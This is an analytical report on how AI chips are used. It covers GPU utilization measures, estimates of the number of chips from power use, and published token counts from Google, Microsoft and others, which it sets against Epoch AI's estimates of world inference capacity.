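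The low average is still plausible. Requests come in bursts, but many businesses give each model its own GPU and buy enough capacity for the busiest hour. Cast AI also reports that customers keep GPUs they don't need because they fear they won't get them back, which worsens the shortage for everyone else. Higher utilization is possible even in this group, since one customer kept a cluster of 136 H200s at 49%.

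Rickard's *The Truth About GPU Utilization* quotes the programmer John Carmack's resignation letter from Meta, in which he complained about seeing the same figure, 5% GPU utilization, in production. One unexplained number from a letter is weak evidence of utilization across Meta's fleet, especially its current one.

### Chips sold and chips running

These percentages all refer to chips already installed in a working cluster. Outside estimates that start from sales figures therefore have to subtract chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have been installed by then if the delay between sale and installation is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

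Part of the delay can come from the server manufacturer, which has to build and ship a server before a cloud company can install it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, notes that GPUs also start running some time after their data center opens.

If the stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and the delay is d years, then

share running = 1 / g^d.

If the stock of chips triples every year, a delay of one quarter means that 76% of chips are running, and a delay of two quarters means that 58% are, close to the 80% and 60% in Epoch AI's figures. If the stock only doubled each year, the same delays would give 84% and 71%. A slowdown in sales would raise the share of chips running even if installation took just as long. If new data centers had to wait longer for electricity, the share would fall even if sales stayed strong.

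The 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that had been sold but were not yet running probably outnumbered those in use at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. An investor who counts them as running can badly underestimate utilization. For example, if 12 million H100-equivalents were running and customers paid for all the hours of 10.8 million, billed utilization would be 90%. Dividing by the 20 million sold would give 54%, and the investor might conclude that the industry had built far too much.

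### Estimating use from electricity

Analysts can estimate chip numbers from electricity use without relying on sales, starting with how much power a data center needs for each chip. For Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Other computing equipment, such as network switches, adds 14% to the server's power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then add 40% to the power of all the computing equipment. The total is 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 times the power of the GPUs.

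Companies often don't specify which of these levels they mean when they announce a data center's power. Colossus 1, for example, has 300 megawatts and about 220,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. An H100 or H200 draws up to 700 watts and a GB200 about 1,200, so the mix of chips that Mirae Asset describes averages about 745 watts per GPU. The two possible readings give:

- If 300 megawatts is the power of the whole site: 300 million / (745 × 2.44) ≈ 165,000 GPUs
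- If it is the power of the computing equipment: 300 million / (745 × 1.74) ≈ 231,000 GPUs

The second result is close to the actual number. An outsider who chose the first reading would have missed a quarter of the chips. Requests for grid connections are an even rougher guide. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers use only about half of the capacity they request.

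Power capacity shows how many chips a site can run, but not how hard they work. For that, outsiders need to know how much electricity the site actually uses. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization).

Turning the formula around gives an estimate of utilization:

utilization = (average power − idle power) / (operating power − idle power)

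Utilization estimates based on power draw depend heavily on idle power. For a group of servers that draw an average of 60% of their operating power, estimated utilization is 50% if an idle server draws 20% of its operating power, 43% if it draws 30%, and 20% if it draws 50%.

Experts disagree about how high idle power is in practice. Based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Smith and colleagues assume that it is 20% of rated power (the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications). Some industry experts told them it could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, because operators change the settings to keep servers ready for the next request. A hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the 20% figure but did not confirm that it holds after customers change the settings.

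### Why a waiting chip can look busy

GPUs can be idle in more than one way. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They call a GPU "execution-idle" when a program is loaded but, for at least five seconds, all available measures of computing and memory activity stay below 5% and data transfers stay below 1 gigabyte per second.

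An L40S, a GPU with a maximum power of 350 watts, drew about 110 watts while execution-idle, meaning that a program was loaded but the chip was doing almost no work. Once the program ended, it drew about 35 watts. An electricity meter would thus register three times the true idle power during execution-idle periods. Among jobs that lasted at least two hours, these periods took up 19.7% of the time with a program loaded and 10.7% of the energy. Nearly half of these periods followed a data transfer between the GPU and its host computer, which suggests that the program was waiting for data.

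The effect is largest in inference, where a model has to stay loaded between requests. Long-running university services used 48% of their energy while execution-idle, compared with 6% for training. Lei and colleagues also replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure cloud using a 13-billion-parameter model on L40S GPUs, and the share ranged from 7% to 65% depending on the pattern. However, a small model on a fixed number of GPUs is not a good stand-in for a large service, which can move requests around or shut down spare copies of a model.

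Over the month, the cluster's GPUs used 41.6% of the electricity they would have used at maximum power. This figure is not a utilization rate. It can overstate utilization because waiting chips use electricity without doing work, and understate it because working chips often run below maximum power. The busy rate can also mislead, because a GPU waiting for others in a large training run often keeps a small communication program running, so nvidia-smi shows it as busy.

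### The Lawrence Berkeley assumptions

Forecasting electricity use requires an assumption about chip utilization. Smith and colleagues use the following values for AI servers in the United States.

| Assumption or result | Reference case | High-inference case | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization in training | 80% | 80% | 75–85% |
| Utilization in inference, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 20–30% |
| Idle power, as a share of rated power | 20% | 30% | 20–30% |
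| Average lifetime of AI chips | 5 years | 5 years | 4–5.5 years |
| Electricity use of all US data centers, 2030 | 649 TWh | 782 TWh | 521–843 TWh |

"Utilization" here means the average computing load as a share of the maximum. A server that is actively training counts as almost fully loaded, so the 80% figure is compatible with an MFU of 40%. It is closer to Uptime Institute's measure of the share of time in operation. Smith and colleagues also assume that training's share of the power drawn by AI servers will fall from about 35% in 2024 to about 20% in 2030, so the utilization figure for inference matters most.

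That figure is also the least certain. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40%. Smith and colleagues lowered it to 20% after several experts told them that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them underused the rest of the time. They based the new value on the 2024 report's assumption for ordinary company data centers, and they acknowledge that there is little verifiable data. It may be too low for AI developers that are short of compute, since they have good reason to fill quiet hours with other work. Because the 20% is assumed rather than measured, analysts who cite it don't have evidence of weak demand for AI.

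In the high-inference case, total electricity use is 20.6% higher with the same machines. If US data centers used a fifth more electricity than expected, forecasters could not tell from that alone whether operators had installed more chips, kept the existing ones busier, or left them idling at higher power.

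## Token volumes and what they count

Few AI companies publish utilization rates, but several announce how many tokens their models process. In his speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption (Pichai, 2026). A token count normally includes both a model's input and its output. It rises when more people use AI, but also when requests get longer or a company adds AI to a product that already has billions of users.

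### The published figures

Google has the longest series. Its totals cover tokens "across our surfaces", meaning its products and services. Google also reports its API traffic in tokens per minute at earnings calls. The API is the interface outside developers use to send requests to Google's models. The totals in the table come from Pichai's 2026 speech and from Pichai (2025), which also gives the earliest API rate. Later API rates come from Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The most recent rate comes from Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The last column multiplies each API rate by the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month.

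| Date | All surfaces, tokens a month | API, tokens a minute | API, tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – | – |
| June 2025 (announced in July) | 980 trillion | – | – |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 7 billion | 300 trillion |
| Early 2026 | – | 10 billion | 430 trillion |
| April 2026 | – | 16 billion | 690 trillion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 19 billion | 820 trillion |
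| July 2026 | – | 22 billion | 950 trillion |
| October 2026 | – | nearly 32 billion | 1,380 trillion |

By October 2026, Google's API was processing about as many tokens as all of Google's surfaces had a year earlier. Google does not define "surfaces" precisely, but the total seems to include the API, because Pichai presents it as evidence of what outside developers build as well as of Google's own products. If it does, the API made up 23% of the total in October 2025 and 26% in May 2026, and the rest came from Google's own products and internal work, where nobody pays by the token. Pichai gave no new total in July, so any total for October 2026 is a guess. If the API's share was still about a quarter, the total was around 5.5 quadrillion (5,500 trillion) tokens a month.

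Microsoft's figures are narrower, covering only Foundry, the platform on which it sells access to models from many developers. In April 2025 Microsoft said that Foundry had processed over 100 trillion tokens in the third quarter of its fiscal year, 50 trillion of them in the last month (quoted in Tunguz, 2025). In July it reported over 500 trillion for the full fiscal year, more than seven times the previous year's total. If neither of the first two quarters was bigger than the third, the first three add up to roughly 300 trillion at most, which leaves at least 200 trillion for the fourth.

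The series ends there, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave no total on the April or July 2026 calls. In April, Microsoft (2026) reported that over 300 customers were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each on Foundry that year. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that the number of customers at an annual rate of one trillion had grown fourfold. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that by October Nadella was talking about growth in usage-based billing and said he did not want customers to feel they were "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible for little benefit.

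OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing over 6 billion tokens a minute, slightly less than Google's API at the time. That figure leaves out ChatGPT, its main product. China's National Data Administration put the country's use at over 30 trillion tokens a day in June 2025, up from 100 billion a day at the start of 2024. The June rate is about 900 trillion tokens a month. Google alone processed slightly more than that in the same month, though nobody has shown that the two totals were counted the same way.

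In December 2025 OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, published a study of 100 trillion tokens with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google was processing that many every two or three days, but the study is useful for its detail. The average request had grown to about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, so input made up about 94% of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around for models, so the split may be quite different in a chatbot.

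### Mistakes with units and thresholds

Companies report tokens per minute, month, quarter or year, which makes it easy to confuse the units. Tunguz mistook the daily volume of Microsoft's Foundry platform, 1.7 trillion tokens, for its monthly volume, which was 50 trillion. He then divided by 30 again and concluded that Google processed 574 times as many tokens as Foundry. The correct ratio is 980 trillion to 50 trillion, or about 20. Even this ratio compares all of Google's tokens with those of a single Microsoft platform, at dates a few months apart. Tunguz also used the mistaken figure to infer that agents in Microsoft's products accounted for less than 1% of AI inference on its cloud, so that estimate is unsupported.

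Token thresholds are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. In early 2026 Tunguz compared nearly 350 Google customers that had each processed over 100 billion tokens in December alone with over 250 Microsoft customers headed for a trillion in a year. The two thresholds are nearly the same, since 100 billion tokens a month is 1.2 trillion a year, but Tunguz described Microsoft's as ten times higher.

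Counts of large customers are also a weak substitute for total token volume. Google reported nearly 150 Cloud customers above a trillion tokens a year in October 2025, 330 in April 2026 and nearly 500 in July. Thirty-five of the 330 had passed ten trillion. Together, the 330 processed at least 35 × 10 + 295 × 1 = 645 trillion tokens in a year, but the real amount could be several times higher. A customer that grows from two trillion to nine trillion does not change the count above one trillion or the count above ten trillion.

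### Users, requests and tokens per request

A simple identity separates the possible reasons for growth:

**tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request**

The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and over 900 million a year later, about 2.25 times as many. Daily requests grew more than sevenfold, so requests per user grew about 3.1-fold (7 / 2.25). Google does not publish a token total for the app, so the change in tokens per request is unknown. Google's token total across all surfaces grew 6.7-fold in the same year, close to the growth in the app's requests. Because that total also includes Search, the API and much else, tokens per request in the app could have doubled or halved over the same period.

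The distinction matters for forecasting because each factor has different limits. The number of users cannot grow as fast as the token count for long. According to Rijo, the Gemini app grew about 5% in the three months to October 2026, when it passed one billion monthly users, while API traffic grew 40%. Requests per user are also limited, as long as people type them. Tokens per request have no obvious limit, and the developer largely controls them by choosing how long a model reasons and how much text it reads before answering.

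Agents carry out tasks in many steps, which makes it harder to split token volume into the number of requests and the tokens per request. One instruction to an agent may set off hundreds of calls to the model. A company can report the same growth as more requests if it counts the calls, or as more tokens per request if it counts the instruction.

### Where additional tokens come from

Reasoning models generate extra tokens that users often see only in summary or not at all. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* suggests that such models were an important reason for the jump from 480 trillion to 980 trillion tokens. It cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version.

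Moving a small share of requests to such a model can double token volume, even with no new users or additional questions. Suppose all requests use the same number of tokens at first, and then one in sixteen moves to a model that uses 17 times as many. The total becomes 15/16 + 17/16 = 2 times what it was. The real effect of a given shift was probably smaller, since everyday questions may need less reasoning than test questions, and a request also includes input that reasoning does not lengthen.

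Agents add tokens in a different way. At each step, the model receives the whole history of the task again. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and whose history grows by 1,000 tokens per step: 200 that it writes and 800 that come back from a tool, such as search results or error messages. Over 50 steps, it reads

50 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,725,000 tokens

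and writes 10,000. The count is thus 1,735,000, although the task involved only 60,000 tokens of distinct text. If the same agent takes 100 steps, the count is about 5,970,000, or 3.4 times as many tokens for twice as many steps. Longer tasks therefore raise token counts faster than they raise the amount of work the agent does.

Providers avoid most of the repeated arithmetic by caching the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and loading them when the same text comes back. In the 50-step example, about 97% of the tokens could come from the cache. Cached tokens still take up memory, and the chip still has to read their stored data. Pichai did not specify in his announcements whether Google's totals include cached tokens. If they do, the growth of agents could multiply the count while increasing the number of chips Google needs by much less.

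Some tokens come from features that users didn't ask for. Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a model, above many ordinary search results. They had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. If each user triggered one summary a day, and each summary took 5,000 tokens, mostly for the web pages the model reads, the feature would use 375 trillion tokens a month, or 12% of Google's total. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. At that scale, Google could add or remove hundreds of trillions of tokens a month by changing how often the summaries appear, without any change in what people want from AI.

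Google's own engineers are another source of tokens. Its internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and over three trillion a day in May. The May rate is about 90 trillion a month, close to a fifth of what all of Google processed monthly a year earlier. This use brings in no revenue, but the figure may be the most interesting one in the speech for judging how much AI speeds up AI research.

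The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* notes that Google does not report images, video and audio separately. Users had generated more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026. At 1,300 tokens per image, that is 65 trillion tokens since the models launched, or 2% of a single month's total. Video that a model reads can add far more tokens. At 300 tokens per second, an hour of video counts as over a million tokens, even if the user only wants a one-line answer. Nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, used voice or images by the end of 2025.

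Even for plain text, companies count in different units. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and one may cut a page into 1,000 tokens while another cuts the same page into 1,200. The gap can be wider in languages that a tokenizer handles badly. A developer's token counts also shift when it changes its tokenizer, so a 20% jump in a month might reflect only that change.

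Adding up companies' figures may also count the same token more than once. Microsoft's Foundry sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. If OpenRouter passes a customer's request for an OpenAI model to Foundry, then OpenRouter, Microsoft and possibly OpenAI can all count its tokens. Tunguz once added up 88 trillion tokens a day for the industry, with separate entries for OpenAI and for Microsoft's cloud, which serves OpenAI's models. He said his estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic came "from thin air". Any comparison of world token use with the capacity of the world's chips has to account for this overlap.

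### Equal counts, unequal compute

Google's count of 1.3 quadrillion tokens is a poor measure of both use and computing load. The Decoder called it a measure of computing load and not of use, but two services can report the same number of tokens and differ more than a hundredfold in the arithmetic they perform.

On top of the two operations per active parameter (each parameter the model uses for the token), attention adds roughly

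4 × layers × width × earlier tokens

operations, where layers is the number of processing stages in the model and width is how many numbers represent a token at each stage. This holds for standard attention. Many recent models use cheaper variants.

Suppose two imaginary services each process one million tokens. A customer support chatbot runs a small model on short conversations, and 90% of its tokens are cached instructions. A legal research tool runs a larger model on new documents of 80,000 tokens, which are not in the cache. Each token in these documents has an average of 40,000 tokens before it. The larger model has 60 layers and a width of 8,000, so attention takes an average of 4 × 60 × 8,000 × 40,000, or about 77 billion, operations per token.

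| | Support chatbot | Legal research tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the published count | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share that comes from the cache | 90% | 0% |
| Tokens the model has to process | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Active parameters | 4 billion | 40 billion |
| Operations per token for the parameters | 8 billion | 80 billion |
| Operations per token for attention | negligible | 77 billion |
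| Total operations | 0.8 × 10^15 | 157 × 10^15 |

Without any extreme assumptions, the legal tool does almost 200 times as much arithmetic. Model size accounts for a factor of ten, caching for another ten and document length for nearly two.

Input and output tokens can differ even more in chip time than in arithmetic, because decode, which produces the output tokens, is memory-bound. In tests by Siavashi and colleagues, the same number of operations took about twelve times as long in decode as in prefill. Larger batches narrow this gap, but a million output tokens still take more chip time than a million input tokens.

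The compute behind a token also changes over time. Google lowered the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, so it could serve about 4.5 times as many units for the same money. Google did not say what a unit is, but if it is a token, and if costs fell just as fast in the year to May 2026, then serving 6.7 times as many tokens cost only about 1.5 times as much. Microsoft reported that it quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads in the first seven months of 2026. Converting either company's token growth directly into demand for chips would have greatly overestimated that demand.

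A better model can use fewer tokens, so an improvement can look like a decline in use in token volumes. Microsoft reported that its coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash cut median token use in GitHub Copilot by 10%, while developers accepted more of its code.

### The slowdown of October 2025

Google's announcement of 1.3 quadrillion tokens can be used to test token counts as a forecasting tool, because later figures can be compared with the conclusion several commentators drew from it. Tunguz (2025) calculated that Google had added 250 trillion tokens per month between May and July 2025 but only 107 trillion per month between July and October, and asked whether growth was slowing. The Decoder wrote that growth had slowed and that Google's presentation did not mention the slowdown.

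The arithmetic was correct, but with so few data points, moving one date by a month can double a growth rate. The Decoder places the 980 trillion in June, not July. If the 480 trillion was May's total, Google added 500 trillion tokens in a single month, and the slowdown was much sharper than Tunguz thought. If each announcement instead described the last complete month, the totals are for April, June and September. The gaps are then two and three months, which gives exactly the rates Tunguz reported.

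Over the next seven months, Google's token volume rose from 1,300 trillion to 3,200 trillion. It grew by about 270 trillion per month, faster than before the supposed slowdown. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for May 2026 by extending earlier trends from October 2025.

| Trend extended from October 2025 | Forecast for May 2026 | Compared with the actual 3,200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
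| 107 trillion more each month, as in July–October 2025 | 2,050 trillion | 36% too low |
| 10% growth each month, as in July–October 2025 | 2,500 trillion | 21% too low |
| 250 trillion more each month, as in May–July 2025 | 3,050 trillion | 5% too low |
| 38% growth each month, as in May 2024–May 2025 | 12,600 trillion | four times too high |

The forecast in the third row probably came close by luck. Google had not previously added a constant number of tokens each month, and there was no particular reason to expect it to start.

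The commentators were right that growth slowed in percentage terms. Google's token total grew about 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and not quite sevenfold in the year after. But a reader who concluded that demand for AI was leveling off would have been wrong, and an investor would have cared more about demand than about the growth rate.

Tunguz wrote that the figures raised more questions than they answered, and listed four possible explanations: Google might be limiting free users, lacking data center capacity, seeing a different mix of internal and external use, or running more efficiently. None of these is a fall in demand. A token count includes only the requests a company served, so a chip shortage can produce the same curve as a lack of customers. Google warned in 2025 that it would be short of capacity through the end of that year, and in July 2026 Pichai still described the company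 as "supply constrained".

Within weeks, there was evidence against weak demand. At the end of October 2025, Pichai reported that queries in the Gemini app had tripled from the second quarter to the third. Google's total token count rose by only a third between the June and October figures. The periods do not match exactly, and the app accounts for only part of the total, but people were clearly not losing interest in the app during the apparent slowdown.

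Google's token count may have grown unusually fast in the spring of 2025. If Google moved a large amount of traffic to reasoning models around then, the count would have jumped once and then resumed its normal growth, which would look like a slowdown to anyone who took the jump as the trend. The available figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because Google has never reported reasoning tokens separately.

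The API series provides a partial check. It grew from 7 to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute between October 2025 and October 2026, doubling about every five and a half months. Google's total doubled at almost the same rate between October 2025 and May 2026. Two series with similar growth over most of a year are better evidence than one series over three months, but these two are not independent, because the total appears to include the API and a change in how Google counts would affect both.

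### What a useful disclosure would contain

Developers could make their token counts far more informative by reporting fresh input, cached input and output separately. They commonly charge a different price for each, so their billing systems already have to track all three.

| Breakdown | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Fresh input and cached input | How much text the models actually process, and how much agents merely send again |
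| Visible output and reasoning tokens | Whether growth comes from more answers or from longer reasoning |
| Model class, such as small, medium and large | Roughly how much arithmetic a token requires |
| Customers' API use, the company's own products, and internal use | How much of the volume brings in revenue |
| Requests by users and automatic features | Whether people chose to use AI |
| Text, images, audio and video | Whether a new format explains a jump |
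| Own models and other developers' models | Which tokens another company may also have counted |

With the token types and model classes, outsiders could estimate compute by adding up, for each class,

**2 × active parameters × (fresh input + visible output + reasoning tokens)**

and correcting for attention where texts are long. They would still have to estimate the active parameters of closed models, but a range for each class would be much better than one unknown average for everything from search summaries to programming agents.

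Suppose a company reports 1,000 trillion tokens one month and 1,300 trillion the next, an increase of 30%. If 700 trillion of the first month's tokens and 1,000 trillion of the second's were cached, the models processed 300 trillion uncached tokens in both months. The increase came entirely from the company's agents rereading cached text, so the amount of computation it needed did not change.

Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret. Rivals could use the share of reasoning tokens or the traffic of each model to work out costs and profit margins. Percentages would reveal less than absolute numbers, and six-month-old figures would reveal less still. Google could report what share of its tokens Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro each handle without disclosing the size of any model. Disclosing just the share of tokens that come from the cache would remove a possible tenfold error from estimates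 of the compute behind a token count.

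## How many tokens the world's chips can serve

Token counts are easier to interpret next to an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the main Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much input text the model has to process for each request. The world's traffic seems to have needed only a few percent of that capacity, although chips were in short supply at the time.

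### The reference model and chips

A chip's output depends on which model it runs, so Epoch AI assumed that every chip runs Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on the ECI. Developers of closed models rarely reveal how large their models are, but Kimi K2.6 is known to have one trillion parameters and to use 32 billion of them per token. Its ECI score of 152 is close to that of GPT-5 from August 2025 and 8 points below that of GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

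The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI assumes they all work in racks of 72 linked chips. It considers three kinds of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. General-use requests have 8,000 tokens of input, and the two kinds of agent request have 25,000 and 128,000. It also requires every user to receive at least 35 tokens per second, about the minimum speed people find acceptable.

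### Prefill, decode and batching

Chips can do arithmetic and move data to and from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace in both stages of inference:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

If a GB200 rack serves a batch of B users, each with 8,000 tokens of input, prefill requires 64 billion operations per token for the parameters (2 × 32 billion), or about 5.1 × 10^14 per user. The rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention raises the total to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack also has to read the 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 0.9 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second. It reads them once for the whole batch, so arithmetic takes much longer than moving data for all but the smallest batches.

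In decode, the rack must read the parameters again for each of the 1,000 output tokens. These reads take 868 milliseconds in total, whether the batch has one user or hundreds. The rack must also read each user's KV cache, which is the stored data about that user's earlier text.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 8,000 tokens | 1 ms per user | 0.9 ms for the batch |
| Decode of 1,000 tokens | 0.5 ms per user | 868 ms for the batch, plus 0.5 ms per user |

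Operators can save time by starting on the next batch's prefill, which needs mostly arithmetic, while the current batch's decode keeps the memory busy. The total time is then the larger of the two column sums:

time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919. The rack therefore writes 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, or about 109,000 per second. With 869 users, both steps take about 1,300 milliseconds, and the rack writes 667,000 tokens per second. Adding users beyond that point doesn't increase this rate, because twice as many users take twice as long.

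Fewer users are enough to reach this limit when inputs are longer, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input's length. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, 130 users are enough.

Epoch AI also assumes that operators use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves one reading of the parameters. This triples decode speed for a given batch, but it helps only while memory is the bottleneck. For short requests, it mainly lets a rack reach its maximum output with fewer users.

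### Calibration against real tests

These calculations assume perfect hardware and software. To correct them, Epoch AI used 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs come from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as a vendor-neutral benchmark of chips and the software that serves models on them. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds for each decoding step. The 30% figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other.

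For short requests, the correction lowers the estimate for each GB200 rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. Multiplying by 65% alone would give nearly the same result, because arithmetic is the bottleneck. With 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 faster GB300 racks, the total is 20 billion output tokens per second.

Before calibration, the calculation overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput. Those runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figures for full racks are extrapolations.

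### Implied utilization

For demand, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5.1 billion per second. That is four times Google's traffic. Epoch AI compares this total directly with its capacity figures and concludes that the chips could serve all of it, at least with short and medium inputs.

But the total almost certainly includes input tokens, while the capacity figures count only output. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, one token in nine is output, so 5.1 billion tokens per second would include about 560 million output tokens. The last two columns of the table apply this conversion to each kind of request. They are this report's own calculations, not figures from Epoch AI or Exponential View.

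| Input and output per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | World traffic, output tokens per second | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 2.8% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 195 million | 3.3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 7.9% |

After the conversion, the chips could serve the world's traffic even if every request had a long input. Capacity falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but implied utilization rises less than threefold, because longer inputs also reduce the share of tokens that are output.

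The traffic estimate is less reliable than the capacity estimate. It may count some tokens twice, because one company often resells another's models. Even if the traffic estimate were too low by half, implied utilization would stay below 16%.

### Why chips can still be sold out

Part of the explanation is that many customers use larger models than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot charges little more than its costs. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs about 3.75 times as much to produce. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) treat the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as similar in size to Anthropic's largest models. If they are right, Anthropic's largest models are also much larger than K2.6.

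Many of the chips sold were also not yet running, or did other work such as training models and ranking social media posts. Companies that serve language models need spare capacity for the busiest hours.

The next table shows how these reasons could combine, starting from the 3.3% for medium inputs. The 3.75 follows from Epoch AI's guess about margins, and the other values are assumptions for illustration.

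| Adjustment | Assumed value | Utilization after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3% |
| Chip time per token, compared with Kimi K2.6 | 3.75 times | 12% |
| Share of sold chips that are running | 65% | 19% |
| Share of running chips that serve language models | 50% | 38% |
| Average traffic, compared with the busiest hours | 50% | 75% |

Utilization of 75% would leave little room for growth, especially since operators can't always use the largest batches. In the example above, a rack with 100 users produced only a sixth as many tokens as one with 869. Users of agents also expect a quick start. Quilici and colleagues report that, depending on the service, the first token normally has to arrive within 0.2 to 5 seconds in nine out of ten requests.

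Other corrections would lower the 75%. The estimate leaves out the 60% of the world's AI compute that isn't in GB200 and GB300 chips. If those other chips served as many tokens relative to their peak speed, the 75% would fall to 30%. Many tokens also come from models smaller than Kimi K2.6, such as those that summarize search results. Epoch AI treats every input as new, although agents' inputs come mostly from a cache. The dates may not match either, because Epoch AI counts the chips sold by the end of 2025 but doesn't specify which quarter the traffic estimate covers. If it covers the first quarter of 2026, capacity had grown by about a third by the end of that quarter.

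The same token count can therefore suggest a glut or a shortage of chips, depending on which reasonable assumptions the analyst makes. An implied utilization of 3% doesn't mean that 97% of the chips are unnecessary. Implied utilization is more useful for tracking change over time, as long as the analyst keeps the reference model and the types of request the same.

### The Inference Performance Index

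The mix of requests is moving toward long inputs. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and humans used 1.4 trillion. Agents accounted for 84% of the tokens, but most of their tokens came from rereading earlier text.

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* draws on 393 sessions in which people worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, so Epoch AI's longest example is shorter than a typical request here. The sessions aren't a random sample of agent use, since SemiAnalysis collected them internally and included only those with at least 20 requests.

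Quilici and colleagues found that more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. For a request with 142,000 tokens, that leaves about 7,000 new ones, fewer than in Epoch AI's shortest example. But the chips still have to store the data for all 142,000 tokens and read it each time they run the model to continue the answer. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's figures imply that this data, the KV cache, takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 5 gigabytes for 142,000.

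Peak operations per second are therefore a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Jason Li introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its peak rate of 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of raw compute rose by about 77% (4.6 / 2.6).

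The gap comes largely from newer chips, which have improved more in memory and networking than in arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues compared servers using Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 has 50% more memory. Its server handled 384 agents at once, and 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. The B200 server handled 196 agents with only 73% of the input there, so it fetched much more from its host computer's slower memory. The extra memory had a large effect because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount of space and leave the rest for users' data.

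The difference between generations may be even larger, according to Nvidia's own figures. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a GB300 rack can do up to 15 times as much agentic work per megawatt as Hopper, the H100's generation. She attributes this to linking more chips together and to software designed for them. Peak arithmetic speed per watt rose by only about 50% from the H100 to the GB200.

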